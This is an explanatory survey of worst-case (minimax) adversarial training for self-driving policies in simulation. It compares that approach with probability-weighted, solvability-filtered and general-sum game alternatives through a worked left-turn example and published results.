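# Worst-case training of driving policies and its distributionally robust and risk-sensitive alternatives

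## How driving policies are trained against adversarial traffic

Adversarial training develops self-driving software in simulation using two learning algorithms. One improves the driving policy, the function (usually a neural network) that maps what a car observes to its next action. The other controls part of the simulated traffic and is rewarded when the policy fails. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Real drivers do not benefit from hitting one another, and much of the later research has looked for objectives that still protect against rare dangers without assuming that they do.

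### Reinforcement learning for driving

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A simulator tracks the state of the scene, which includes the positions and speeds of the vehicles, the road layout and the traffic lights. The policy receives part of this state and returns an action, such as a steering angle and a level of braking. The simulator then advances the scene by a fraction of a second and assigns a cost that increases with crashes, delay and discomfort. After many simulated drives, an optimiser adjusts the policy's network so that actions that led to a low total cost become more likely. Most papers instead use a reward at each step, which is the cost with its sign flipped, and the total reward over a drive is called the return. The car that the policy controls is called the ego vehicle.

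Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use a typical set-up in *CAT*. Their ego vehicle senses its surroundings through 72 simulated laser beams with a range of 50 metres. It also receives its own speed and heading and the direction of the next two checkpoints on its route. It outputs one number for steering and one for throttle or brake. It earns reward for progress along its lane, loses 1 for hitting another vehicle and loses 10 for leaving the road. Designers choose these rewards and penalties, and badly chosen values will lead the policy to drive oddly.

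Learning this way takes far more experience than a real car could safely collect, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), so researchers use simulators such as Gigaflow, PufferDrive and Waymax, which represent vehicles and lanes as simple objects to run faster. In log-replay training, which *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes, one vehicle learns while the others retrace the recorded paths of human drivers or follow hand-written rules.

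### A left turn across the ego vehicle's path

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction where an oncoming car may turn left across its path. The oncoming car nearly always waits, sometimes turns late and close in front of the ego vehicle, and very occasionally drives head-on into the ego lane. The ego vehicle can keep its speed, slow down or stop. The probabilities below are invented and far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

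| Ego action | Other car waits (0.989) | Other car turns late (0.01) | Other car comes head-on (0.001) | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 50 | 1000 | 1.5 | 1000 |
| Ease off | 1 | 2 | 1000 | 2.0 | 1000 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 400 | 10.4 | 400 |

Stopping always costs some delay. In the head-on case it does not prevent the crash, but it makes the impact less severe.

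Ordinary reinforcement learning minimises the average cost, so the policy learns to keep speed, which has the lowest average of the three actions, 0.01 × 50 + 0.001 × 1000 = 1.5. The head-on case doesn't affect the choice between keeping speed and easing off, because both cost 1000 there. Easing off costs 1 in almost every encounter, which adds about 0.99 to the average, and lowers the cost by 48 in one encounter out of a hundred, which subtracts only about 0.48.

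### Why driving logs hold few dangerous events

That calculation assumes that the late turn and the head-on car appear in the training data at their proper rates, but both are hard to find in driving logs. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers rejected some 70 per cent of those, leaving about 0.03 per cent of the total. The remaining situations are not necessarily dangerous, since the categories include construction zones and furniture lying on the road.

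Crashes are even rarer. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites rates for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the rate of fatal crashes at about one per 100 million miles for a vehicle as safe as a human driver.

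The same two researchers worked out how this affects learning in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). At each training step, the optimiser uses a batch of data to estimate how to adjust the network. Suppose that uneventful driving adds nothing to this estimate on average, and that dangerous events make up one part in 10<sup>r</sup> of the data. Then, under a further independence assumption, an estimate from all the data has at least 10<sup>r</sup> times the variance of an estimate from the dangerous events alone. If one event in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng say that the assumptions simplify the theory and fit best early in training, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact factor. The problem also gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy meets fewer dangerous events to learn from.

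Even at the inflated probabilities of the left-turn example, many batches contain no dangerous events. About one in three batches of 100 encounters drawn at those rates contains neither a late turn nor a head-on car, and about 37 per cent of batches of 1,000 contain no head-on car. A simulator can produce dangerous events on demand, but it is then difficult to decide which ones to produce and how often.

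### The minimax objective

Adversarial training hands that decision to an adversary, the part of the simulation whose training raises the ego vehicle's cost. Write π for the driving policy, ν for the adversary, and 𝒱 for the set of adversaries that the designer permits. The minimax objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\left[\sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where c is the cost of taking action a in state s at time t. The inner part finds, for a given policy, the permitted adversary that makes its expected cost highest. The outer part picks the policy for which that highest cost is lowest. Papers that count in returns write the same thing as a max–min. Ordinary training has no inner maximum: the traffic follows one fixed nominal model, P<sub>0</sub>, usually an estimate from driving logs.

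In the left-turn example, an adversary that can choose freely among the three behaviours does the most damage by coming head-on, whatever the ego vehicle does. The cost is 1000 if the ego vehicle keeps speed, 1000 if it eases off and 400 if it stops, so minimax picks "stop". Minimax ignores the probabilities, so it would give the same answer if head-on cars appeared once in a billion encounters. A policy that followed it literally would stop at the junction for every oncoming car.

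A careful driver eases off, accepting a small delay because cars do sometimes turn late, but does not stop for every car that could swerve. Several objectives lie between the average and the worst case. Some weaken the adversary, some restrict it to traffic models close to the learned one, and one, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Researchers disagree about which objective handles real rare hazards best, and the left-turn table allows a first comparison on equal terms.

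### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Adversarial driving work still follows the training procedure that Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained controllers for five simulated machines, none of them cars, including a pole balanced on a cart and a two-legged walker, while a second network, the adversary, pushed on the machines' bodies. The idea came from robust control, an older branch of engineering that treats errors in a model as extra forces acting on the system. The reasoning is that a controller that can withstand any push the adversary finds should also withstand a floor more slippery than the simulated one.

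At each time step, both networks receive the same state and both act. The simulator returns a reward r to the controller and −r to the adversary, which makes the game zero-sum. Training alternates between the two networks because a controller trained against only one fixed adversary can overfit to that adversary's behavior. First, the adversary's network stays frozen while the controller's is updated a set number of times, each on a fresh batch of simulated runs. Then the controller's network stays frozen while the adversary's is updated. This cycle repeats 100 times for the pole and 500 times for the other machines.

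The designer sets how much force the adversary can apply. At zero force, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very high force makes learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the task from being completed. They report higher average rewards than ordinary training on four of the five tasks, over 50 training runs each, even with no adversary at test time. Their controllers also coped better when the researchers changed a machine's mass or friction. The gain was less consistent among the best single controllers, where adversarial training scored 5854 against 5418 on the walker but slightly below ordinary training on two other machines.

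Later researchers found that the procedure can be unstable and have trouble converging, even in simple systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, according to the literature review in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues credit Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, with first trying the approach on a driving task. The experiment used a three-lane road with no other vehicles, and the adversary disturbed the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum. Under zero-sum rewards, the adversary's best move was almost always the maximum disturbance. As a result, Ma and colleagues found, some policies became too conservative and others failed early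 in training and never recovered. The adversary also became predictable, so policies overfitted to it and did badly against other disturbances.

### Closed-loop adversarial training

In closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), the adversary is another car. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as a max–min over returns and require the adversarial traffic to stay within a feasible set that matches realistic traffic, since otherwise the learned policy would be useless on a road. They prove that minimising the ego vehicle's return is equivalent to maximising the probability of a collision, provided the vehicle keeps heading for its destination and the episode ends at the first collision.

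Each round of CAT starts from a nine-second scene in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of logged traffic. The first second stays as recorded. A motion-forecasting network called DenseTNT then proposes 32 paths that one chosen opponent car might take over the remaining eight seconds, with a probability for each. CAT compares each path with the ego vehicle's last five drives through the scene to estimate how likely it is to cause a collision, then multiplies that likelihood by the path's probability. The opponent takes the path with the highest score. The ego policy drives against it and learns from the outcome, and CAT saves the new drive for the next time it uses that scene. Generating a scene takes about three seconds, compared with two to three minutes for STRIVE, an earlier generator. This speed is necessary to update the attacks as the policy changes over thousands of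 episodes.

Because CAT's score includes each path's probability, CAT is milder than the minimax formula it starts from. In the left-turn example, the head-on path is ten times less probable than the late turn. CAT's opponent would therefore choose the late turn whenever that path was more than a tenth as likely to hit the ego vehicle as the head-on path was. The head-on path might also be too rare to appear among the 32 candidates.

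Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 scenes and tested on 100 others.

| Training method | Crash rate, logged traffic | Crash rate, CAT's adversarial traffic | Route completed, logged traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay only | 19.89% | 43.33% | 72.91% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 15.61% | 30.31% | 62.42% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.15% | 36.96% | 68.89% |
| CAT | 13.43% | 28.15% | 72.47% |

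The comparison in logged traffic is more informative, because CAT generated the adversarial test scenes and its policy had already trained on that kind of attack. The hand-written rules also reduced crashes, but the ego vehicle covered much less of its route, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to over-caution. None of these policies is close to roadworthy, since even the best one crashed in about one in seven nine-second scenes. The figures rank training methods but don't estimate safety on a street. In one illustrated test case, the opponent makes an unprotected left turn and the CAT-trained policy keeps its distance, roughly as the careful driver does.

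Newer work keeps the alternating loop and changes the adversary. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) applies the loop to an unprotected left turn in the traffic simulator SUMO. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues that CAT's opponent aims only at collisions while the ego policy also pursues progress and comfort, so their objectives are not exact opposites. Its method, ADV-0, rewards the adversary with exactly the negative of the ego vehicle's return. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, ADV-0 policies crashed in 24.0 per cent of scenes, compared with 27.9 per cent for CAT and 32.0 per cent for log replay. They also crashed less often than CAT's policies under CAT's own attacks, in 27.1 per cent of scenes compared with 31.3 per cent.

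Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, object that an unconstrained adversary tends to produce crashes that no driving could avoid. The ego vehicle then receives the same large penalty whatever it does, so training gets no signal about which action was better and the policy becomes too cautious. They would permit only scenarios that at least one policy could drive through safely, and they use a rule-based expert driver to steer the scenario generator towards such cases. The head-on column of the left-turn table would be excluded because every action there ends in a crash. Without it, the highest costs are 50 for keeping speed, 2 for easing off and 10 for stopping, so minimax picks "ease off". The drawback is that the policy never practises the stop that would have cut the cost of a real head-on crash from 1000 to 400.

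## The case for training against the worst case

Defenders of worst-case training read the minimax formula as a rule for choosing under ignorance. The designer knows roughly what an oncoming car could do but not how often it will do each thing, and wants a policy that holds up whatever the frequencies turn out to be. The inner maximum is a search for the behaviour that hurts this policy most, and it doesn't assume that other drivers want a crash. An engineer makes the same kind of search when testing a bridge under the heaviest load it may have to bear.

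Real drivers have their own payoffs and mostly brake for one another. Defenders of worst-case training reply that a policy that copes with a car that never brakes will also cope with one that does. This is true in the sense that the worst case sets an upper limit on the policy's cost. In the left-turn example, stopping has a cost of at most 400 against any of the three behaviours. But when the other car waits, as it does nearly every time, stopping has a cost of 10 and keeping speed has a cost of 0. An adversary also adapts to the policy's weak points, which ordinary traffic does not do, so the formula overstates the danger from everyone except the few road users who are hostile.

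### Doing without probabilities

Ordinary training depends on how often each situation occurs, which is hard to estimate, while minimax training does not use these rates. In the left-turn example, keeping speed has the lowest average cost only while late turns stay below about 2 per cent of encounters. That is twice the assumed rate, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about two changes the choice. The rate of head-on cars is even harder to estimate, because a designer who watches 3,000 encounters and sees no head-on cars still cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate of one in a thousand.

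Minimax also cannot use what the designer knows about how often head-on cars appear. If late turns occur in 1 per cent of encounters, stopping has the lowest average cost only if head-on cars appear in more than about 1.6 per cent, roughly sixteen times the assumed rate. Knowing only that the head-on rate is below 1 per cent is therefore enough to prefer easing off to stopping, but a minimax policy still stops.

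Working systems tend to reintroduce probabilities, as CAT's score does. In their proof for the score, Zhang and colleagues replace the traffic that makes the return lowest with the most probable path that ends in a collision. This step depends on their reward, which treats a collision as a yes-or-no event. If the penalty grows with the severity of the crash, the two can be different attacks.

### What the bound covers

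The main attraction of the worst case is a guarantee. For a fixed policy π and every adversary ν in the permitted set 𝒱,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}[\text{cost}]\ \le\ \max_{\nu' \in \mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu'}[\text{cost}]$$

The inequality is easy to prove and holds for any mixture of behaviours in the permitted set, including behaviours that no log contains. A policy that stops has an average cost of at most 400 whether head-on cars make up a thousandth of the traffic or half of it, so the limit still holds if the mix of traffic changes after the vehicle goes into service. A low average cost on last year's logs does not guarantee a low average cost after such a change.

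The guarantee requires the right-hand side to be the true maximum, but training with neural networks finds only the worst attack that the search reached. The policy's cost under that attack is a lower bound on the worst-case cost, and the guarantee needs an upper bound. CAT's search considers at most 32 paths for a single opponent. It also assumes that the ego vehicle reacts to the opponent but not the reverse, so the opponent doesn't change course if the ego vehicle brakes.

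Zhang and colleagues measured how much the quality of the search matters. They attacked the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule-based controller that keeps a safe gap to the car ahead. The controller crashed in 71 per cent of scenes when CAT planned its attacks from one stored drive per scene, and in 86 per cent when CAT used five. Taking the weaker search's figure as the worst case would have underestimated the crash rate by 15 points.

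For training, as opposed to certification, a rough search for the worst attack seems to be good enough. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares ADV-0's quick estimate of which attack is worst with full simulation of the candidates. Full simulation found harsher attacks, which cut the ego vehicle's return to 27.6, against 29.9 for the quick estimate. But policies trained with full simulation crashed about as often as those trained with the estimate, in 23.7 per cent of test scenes compared with 24.0. An adversary that always took the single worst candidate also produced weaker policies than one that chose with some randomness. The approximation therefore reduces driving skill only slightly, but it removes the guarantee, because the worst outcome found in training may not be the worst possible.

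### One value for the game

Suppose two cars meet at a gap between parked vehicles that is wide enough for only one car. Either can go first while the other waits, and both arrangements are stable. A policy trained to expect one arrangement may crash into a driver who expects the other. When a game has several equilibria, the designer has to guess which one other drivers will follow.

In a zero-sum game, the designer does not have to make that guess. If each side has finitely many actions and may randomise among them, the lowest expected cost that the ego vehicle can guarantee equals the highest that the adversary can force. Every equilibrium has this value, and a strategy from one equilibrium gives the same expected cost when paired with the opposing strategy from another. In the left-turn example the value is 400, because the ego vehicle can hold the cost to 400 by stopping and the adversary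 can force at least 400 by coming head-on.

Several policies can have the same minimax value. For example, an ego vehicle that is too close to stop might only be able to keep its speed or ease off. Both actions have a worst-case cost of 1000, so minimax ranks them equally, even though easing off lowers the cost by 48 whenever the other car turns late. A sensible tie-break needs a criterion other than the worst case, such as the average cost, which again requires probabilities.

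The theorem also guarantees little for two neural networks trained in turns, because averaging the weights of two networks is not the same as randomising between two policies, and alternating updates may never converge. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves convergence to a unique equilibrium, but only for an idealised game with exact updates and a penalty for departing from realistic traffic. The implemented training leaves that penalty out of the ego vehicle's reward. Although the theory doesn't guarantee stability, none of five runs diverged over two million training steps with either CAT or ADV-0. These runs may still have ended far from the value of the game.

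### How quickly an adversary finds failures

The claim about speed is the easiest to check. In the original 2023 tests of CAT, Zhang and colleagues ran three fixed drivers through 100 scenes, first with the logged traffic and then with one opponent on an adversarial path.

| Driver under attack | Crashed in logged traffic | Crashed under CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retraces the recorded human path | 0% | 91% |
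| Intelligent Driver Model | 34% | 86% |
| Policy already trained on logged scenes | 14% | 69% |

CAT produced about five times as many failures per scene for the trained policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reran CAT against a different trained policy and reports failure rates of 36.8 per cent compared with 16.8 per cent, or about twice as many. Both comparisons start from logged scenes that already involve close interactions. The gain should be much larger against ordinary driving, where nearly every mile is uneventful, but neither set of tests measured it.

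Attacks that cause more crashes do not necessarily make better training. In the rerun, simple hand-written attack rules caused the trained policy to crash in 69.6 per cent of scenes, nearly twice CAT's share. Yet policies trained on those rules crashed slightly more often on average than policies trained with CAT (28.7 per cent against 27.9 per cent).

### Attacks that leave no escape

One explanation is that many of the extra crashes were unavoidable, an objection Mei and colleagues raise. Their examples include a sudden hit from behind out of a blind spot. Making the attacker drive realistically doesn't solve this, because a path can be natural for the other car and still leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a crash.

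A policy learns nothing from such attacks only if every crash carries the same penalty. In the left-turn table, the policy does learn from the head-on car, because stopping softens the impact, but it would learn nothing if the cost of stopping there rose from 400 to 1000. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on how the designer defines the cost.

Nobody can check every possible policy against a scenario, so Mei and colleagues use their rule-based expert to judge whether it is solvable. The expert has complete information about the scene, including the other vehicles' future positions. It brakes for threats from the front or side and speeds up to escape a threat from behind if the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of the route.

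They then adjust the path generator with direct preference optimisation, a technique from language-model training. It takes pairs of outputs, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one. Here both paths in a pair come from the same scene, and the better one is the path the expert survived. If the expert survived none of the scene's paths, the better one is the path on which it got further.

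Unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4 per cent of the total to 0.13 per cent. The new scenarios were about as tight as the old, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds in both sets. The expert could already handle about 96 per cent of the unfiltered generator's scenarios. That figure appears to cover all candidate paths, though, and CAT picks the most dangerous path from each pool, so unavoidable crashes are probably more common among the attacks that reach the policy.

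A policy learns little from a solvable scenario it already handles, so Mei and colleagues also train a second network to predict whether the current policy will succeed in a scene. The network's inputs include the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which indicate how it currently drives. The researchers then sample training scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. In the tenth of scenes with the highest predicted chance of failure, the policy failed 88.5 per cent of the time.

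They trained on 382 scenes and tested on 98 others. The ranges show the spread across training runs.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps until crash rate fell below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | not reached |
| CAT | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 950,002 |
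| Solvable attacks, scenes drawn at random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks, scenes drawn by predicted failure | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 564,274 |

Filtering alone gives a modest gain, and its ranges overlap with CAT's in every column that reports ranges. It also shortens training by 27 per cent in ordinary traffic. The crash rate clearly improves only when the scenes also match the policy's current weaknesses. No run combined that selection with unfiltered attacks, so the experiment cannot show how much of the final gain depends on filtering.

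The results also do not show the excessive caution described in the objection. The CAT-trained policy completed slightly more of its route than the policy trained on log replay, and the two were about equal in CAT's own 2023 tests. Unavoidable attacks seem to waste training time more than they make the policy drive worse, at least when a forecasting model limits the attacker to plausible paths.

The expert also misjudges some scenes. It steers along the lane, so it would reject a scene that a driver could escape only by swerving. It also plans with knowledge of the future, so it can wrongly accept a scene because it braked before any real driver could have seen a reason to. Defenders of worst-case training can still accept the filter, because it keeps the minimax objective and only limits what the adversary may do.

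### What the permitted set decides

Removing the head-on car changes the minimax choice from "stop" to "ease off", and removing the late turn as well changes it again. Each row below gives each action's highest cost when the other car is limited to the behaviours named.

| The other car may | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, turn late or come head-on | 1000 | 1000 | 400 | Stop |
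| Wait or turn late | 50 | 2 | 10 | Ease off |
| Only wait | 0 | 1 | 10 | Keep speed |

Every action is the best worst-case choice for some uncertainty set. The choice changes from "ease off" to "stop" as soon as the set includes the head-on car. If that car appears once in a billion occasions, stopping would be about 9 worse than easing off on nearly every occasion and 600 better on that one. Critics take this as evidence that the designer, by drawing the set's boundary, has already made the decision that the objective was supposed to determine.

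Defenders of worst-case training fairly reply that every method leaves some behaviours out. A policy trained on average cost gives no weight to behaviours missing from the logs, and this can happen without anyone deciding on the omission or noticing it. In worst-case training, designers can write down the set of permitted behaviours, and others can inspect and dispute it. Enlarging the set cannot lower the worst-case cost, so an upper bound proved for a large set also holds for every smaller set inside it.

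In current systems the set is harder to inspect than this suggests. CAT's set is whatever its forecasting network proposes for one car. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this set leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, and that 500 scenes cannot cover every accident-prone situation. ADV-0's guarantee for real roads likewise assumes that real traffic stays within what is plausible under its learned traffic model.

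A designer could define the set by a principle instead of a learned model, but the obvious principles work badly at the junction. A set based on physical limits includes an oncoming car crossing the centre line at any moment, so the ego vehicle stops for every oncoming car. Traffic law forbids turning across a car that has priority, so a set of lawful behaviours excludes the late turn along with the head-on case, and the ego vehicle keeps its speed. To get "ease off", the designer has to include the late turn and exclude the head-on case, and the natural reason for doing so is that only the late turn happens often enough to matter.

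## The case that traffic is not a zero-sum game

One reason to leave the head-on car out of the permitted set is that it is rare, and another is that its driver would be in the crash too. The left-turn table lists costs for the ego vehicle alone, and zero-sum training gives the other driver the negative of each cost. A collision with a cost of 1000 for the ego vehicle then counts as a gain of 1000 for the driver who hit it. Critics argue that this sign is wrong for nearly everyone on the road. They would model driving as a general-sum game, in which both players can lose or gain together.

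### What other drivers stand to lose

The argument starts with crashes, which injure people and damage cars on both sides. Drivers can also gain together, and for this reason merging and crossing an intersection do not fit a zero-sum model, according to *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026). For example, two cars that quickly settle who goes first both lose less time than two that stop and start.

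Drivers also act on this shared interest. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) discusses the left turn from the turning car's side. Human drivers often brake to let an oncoming car turn across their path, which they would never do if they cared only about their own progress. They also open gaps for merging cars on motorways. Drivers who have not seen the ego vehicle are an exception, since they cannot act on any interest in avoiding it.

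The last premise concerns the ego vehicle's own cost, which covers delay and discomfort as well as crashes. A zero-sum adversary is rewarded for raising any part of that cost, including by making the ego vehicle slow down or brake sharply. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that this may draw the adversary away from collisions, and the reward in their own experiment would allow it. At each step, the ego vehicle's reward is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if it collides. Over a 30-step episode, holding the ego vehicle to half its top speed lowers its total reward by up to 15 points. A crash at step 20 lowers the total by 1 point, plus at most 10 for the missed driving if the crash ends the episode.

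Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 10 would reverse that order, so a zero-sum game with a heavy enough crash penalty can avoid the nuisance problem. No choice of weights can correct the sign of the other driver's payoff, though, because in a zero-sum game a crash counts as a gain for the other driver, even though it harms them too.

### The left turn with costs for both drivers

Suppose the other driver's cost for waiting is 1, because of the delay. The other driver's cost for turning late is 50 if the ego vehicle keeps its speed and 0 otherwise. If the other driver comes head-on, both have the same cost. Each cell below gives the ego vehicle's cost first and the other driver's second.

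| Ego action | Other car waits | Other car turns late | Other car comes head-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0, 1 | 50, 50 | 1000, 1000 |
| Ease off | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1000, 1000 |
| Stop | 10, 1 | 10, 0 | 400, 400 |

The other driver's cost is at least 400 for coming head-on and at most 1 for waiting, so a driver with these costs never comes head-on, whatever they expect the ego vehicle to do. With that column removed, stopping is never the ego vehicle's best action, because easing off has a lower cost in both remaining columns.

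Two pairs of actions are then stable. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, the other driver does best to wait, and if the other driver waits, the ego vehicle does best to keep its speed. If instead the ego vehicle eases off, the other driver does best to turn, and if the other driver turns, the ego vehicle does best to ease off. Game theorists call each of these pairs a Nash equilibrium, because neither driver can lower their own cost by changing action alone. (There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, with the other car turning about 2 per cent of the time.)

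Including the other driver's costs in the model rules out the head-on car without any estimate of how often it appears. But the original table includes one head-on car in every thousand encounters. Drivers who fall asleep or lose control can drift into the oncoming lane without choosing to, and a model in which every driver chooses well gives this a probability of zero.

### How hostile a driver has to be

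Real drivers are neither perfectly selfish nor perfectly hostile, and psychologists have a measure for what lies between. Social value orientation describes how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome compared with their own. Schwarting and colleagues write it as an angle φ, and assume that a driver maximises

$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

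where the two r terms are the driver's own reward and the other person's. At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° they count both rewards equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90° they care only about the other person. A competitive driver, at −45°, tries to maximise their lead over the other.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) place simulated attackers on the same scale in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*. An attacker that maximizes α times its own reward minus the ego vehicle's reward has an angle of −arctan(1/α). A strict zero-sum adversary gives no weight to its own reward, so α is 0 and its angle is −90°.

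With the left-turn costs, a driver comes head-on only if they value harm to the ego vehicle more than their own safety. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, a head-on crash costs each side 1000, which the other driver weighs as 1000 × (cos φ + sin φ). This sum is negative, making the crash attractive, only when φ is below −45°. If the ego vehicle eases off or stops, the threshold moves by less than one degree.

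According to Schwarting and colleagues, studies of social preferences class about 40 per cent of people as selfish and about 50 per cent as prosocial. Those studies measure how people divide rewards with someone else, not how they drive. The scale also gives an odd result near −45°, where competitive drivers care only about the difference between the two outcomes, so a crash that hurts both sides equally doesn't deter them.

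Schwarting and colleagues also tested the measure on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their program generated the path a driver would take at each candidate angle, chose the angle whose path best matched the driver's actual movement, and used that angle to predict the rest of the merge. The baseline model treated each driver as acting alone.

| Model of the drivers | Squared prediction error, relative to the baseline |
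|---|---|
| Each driver acts alone | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

Treating the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error by only 5 per cent. Most of the 25 per cent improvement came from letting drivers care about one another to differing degrees, which supports the claim that drivers take each other's interests into account. Merging drivers were estimated to be more competitive than the others, so the same person may weigh other drivers' interests differently in a different manoeuvre. However, ordinary merges are weak evidence about the encounters that end in crashes.

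### Which equilibrium to expect

A general-sum model that predicts two stable outcomes does not determine what the ego vehicle should do. The ego vehicle has a lower cost in the equilibrium where it keeps its speed (0 instead of 2), while the other driver has a lower cost in the one where they turn (0 instead of 1). If each side acts on the equilibrium it prefers, the ego vehicle keeps its speed, the other car turns, and each incurs a cost of 50. In the opposite mismatch, the ego vehicle eases off, the other car waits, and each incurs a cost of only 1.

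Knowing the other driver's angle narrows the outcome to one equilibrium only if that driver is unusually generous. Above 45°, the other driver waits whether the ego vehicle keeps its speed or slows down, so only the first equilibrium remains, whereas both remain if the other driver is selfish.

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, found the same structure in simulations of agents crossing one another's paths. With two agents there were two equilibria, and whoever went first did slightly better. With three agents there were eight. To estimate which equilibrium the others are following, their robot solves the game from many random starting points, 50 in the three-agent case, and compares each solution with the movements it has observed so far. It then plays its own part in the solution that fits best.

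Over 100 simulated runs with three agents, this lowered the costs of all three, compared with a robot that kept to a randomly chosen equilibrium. With five agents, the method averaged 3.2 seconds per planning step, which is too slow for real-time driving. The simulated humans may also have made the problem easier than real ones would, because they always followed an equilibrium of the same game that the robot was solving. Peters and colleagues also assume that humans have already agreed among themselves on which equilibrium to follow.

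*A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021) reports an experiment in which people played a game about a single-track road. Only two of the strategies, one careful and one aggressive, could form part of a Nash equilibrium, and only a small portion of the participants followed either. A robot that assumes a driver's movements follow an equilibrium strategy may therefore be wrong.

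The designer can instead fix the choice of equilibrium in advance. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) has racing cars agree beforehand on "rules of the road", which pick the equilibrium with the largest payoff for the leading car. Traffic law plays a similar role at the junction. It gives the ego vehicle priority, which selects the equilibrium in which the other car waits. In the original table, 98.9 per cent of drivers wait, as that rule requires, and 1 per cent turn late despite it.

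Another approach lets the ego vehicle move first and assumes that the other driver will adapt. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the left-turn example, the ego vehicle would keep its speed and expect the other driver to wait. *ALGAMES* (2019) warns that this kind of solution can make the leader too aggressive or the follower too passive. A policy that learned to lead would rely on other drivers to brake, and would incur a penalty of 50 whenever the other driver failed to notice it.

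If the designer is unsure which equilibrium drivers will follow, it makes sense to estimate how often they turn late. The threshold from average-cost training then applies again, and easing off is better on average than keeping speed if the rate is above about 2 per cent. Because of the payoffs, the designer no longer needs to know how often head-on cars appear, but still needs the rate of late turns.

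*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) bounds how much worse any equilibrium can be than the best joint outcome, without choosing among the equilibria. In the left-turn example, the lowest total cost for the two drivers is 1, when the ego vehicle keeps its speed and the other car waits. The equilibrium in which the other car turns has a total cost of 2. Such a bound is useful for planning a road network, but it doesn't cover two drivers who expect different equilibria, and here their mismatch costs 100 in total. Equilibrium selection was still an open problem when *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) proposed a new way to resolve it for two vehicles in a tight space.

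### Zero-sum training as a design tool

Defenders of zero-sum training can accept all of these payoffs, because they treat the game as a method for producing a policy and judge the method by how the policy drives. Mei and colleagues, for example, want to restrict the adversary to crashes that a driver could avoid, yet they still write the training problem as a min–max game in which the attacker minimises the policy's return.

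The left-turn example gives this reply some support. Once the other driver's own interests have ruled out the head-on car, minimax picks "ease off", and the ego vehicle's cost is at most 2 whichever equilibrium the other driver has in mind. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess which one it is. A general-sum model can define which behaviours to permit, and a zero-sum objective can then choose among the ego vehicle's actions. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* moves away from zero-sum rewards because it considers them too restrictive for driving, but even it acknowledges that they make performance guarantees possible under attack.

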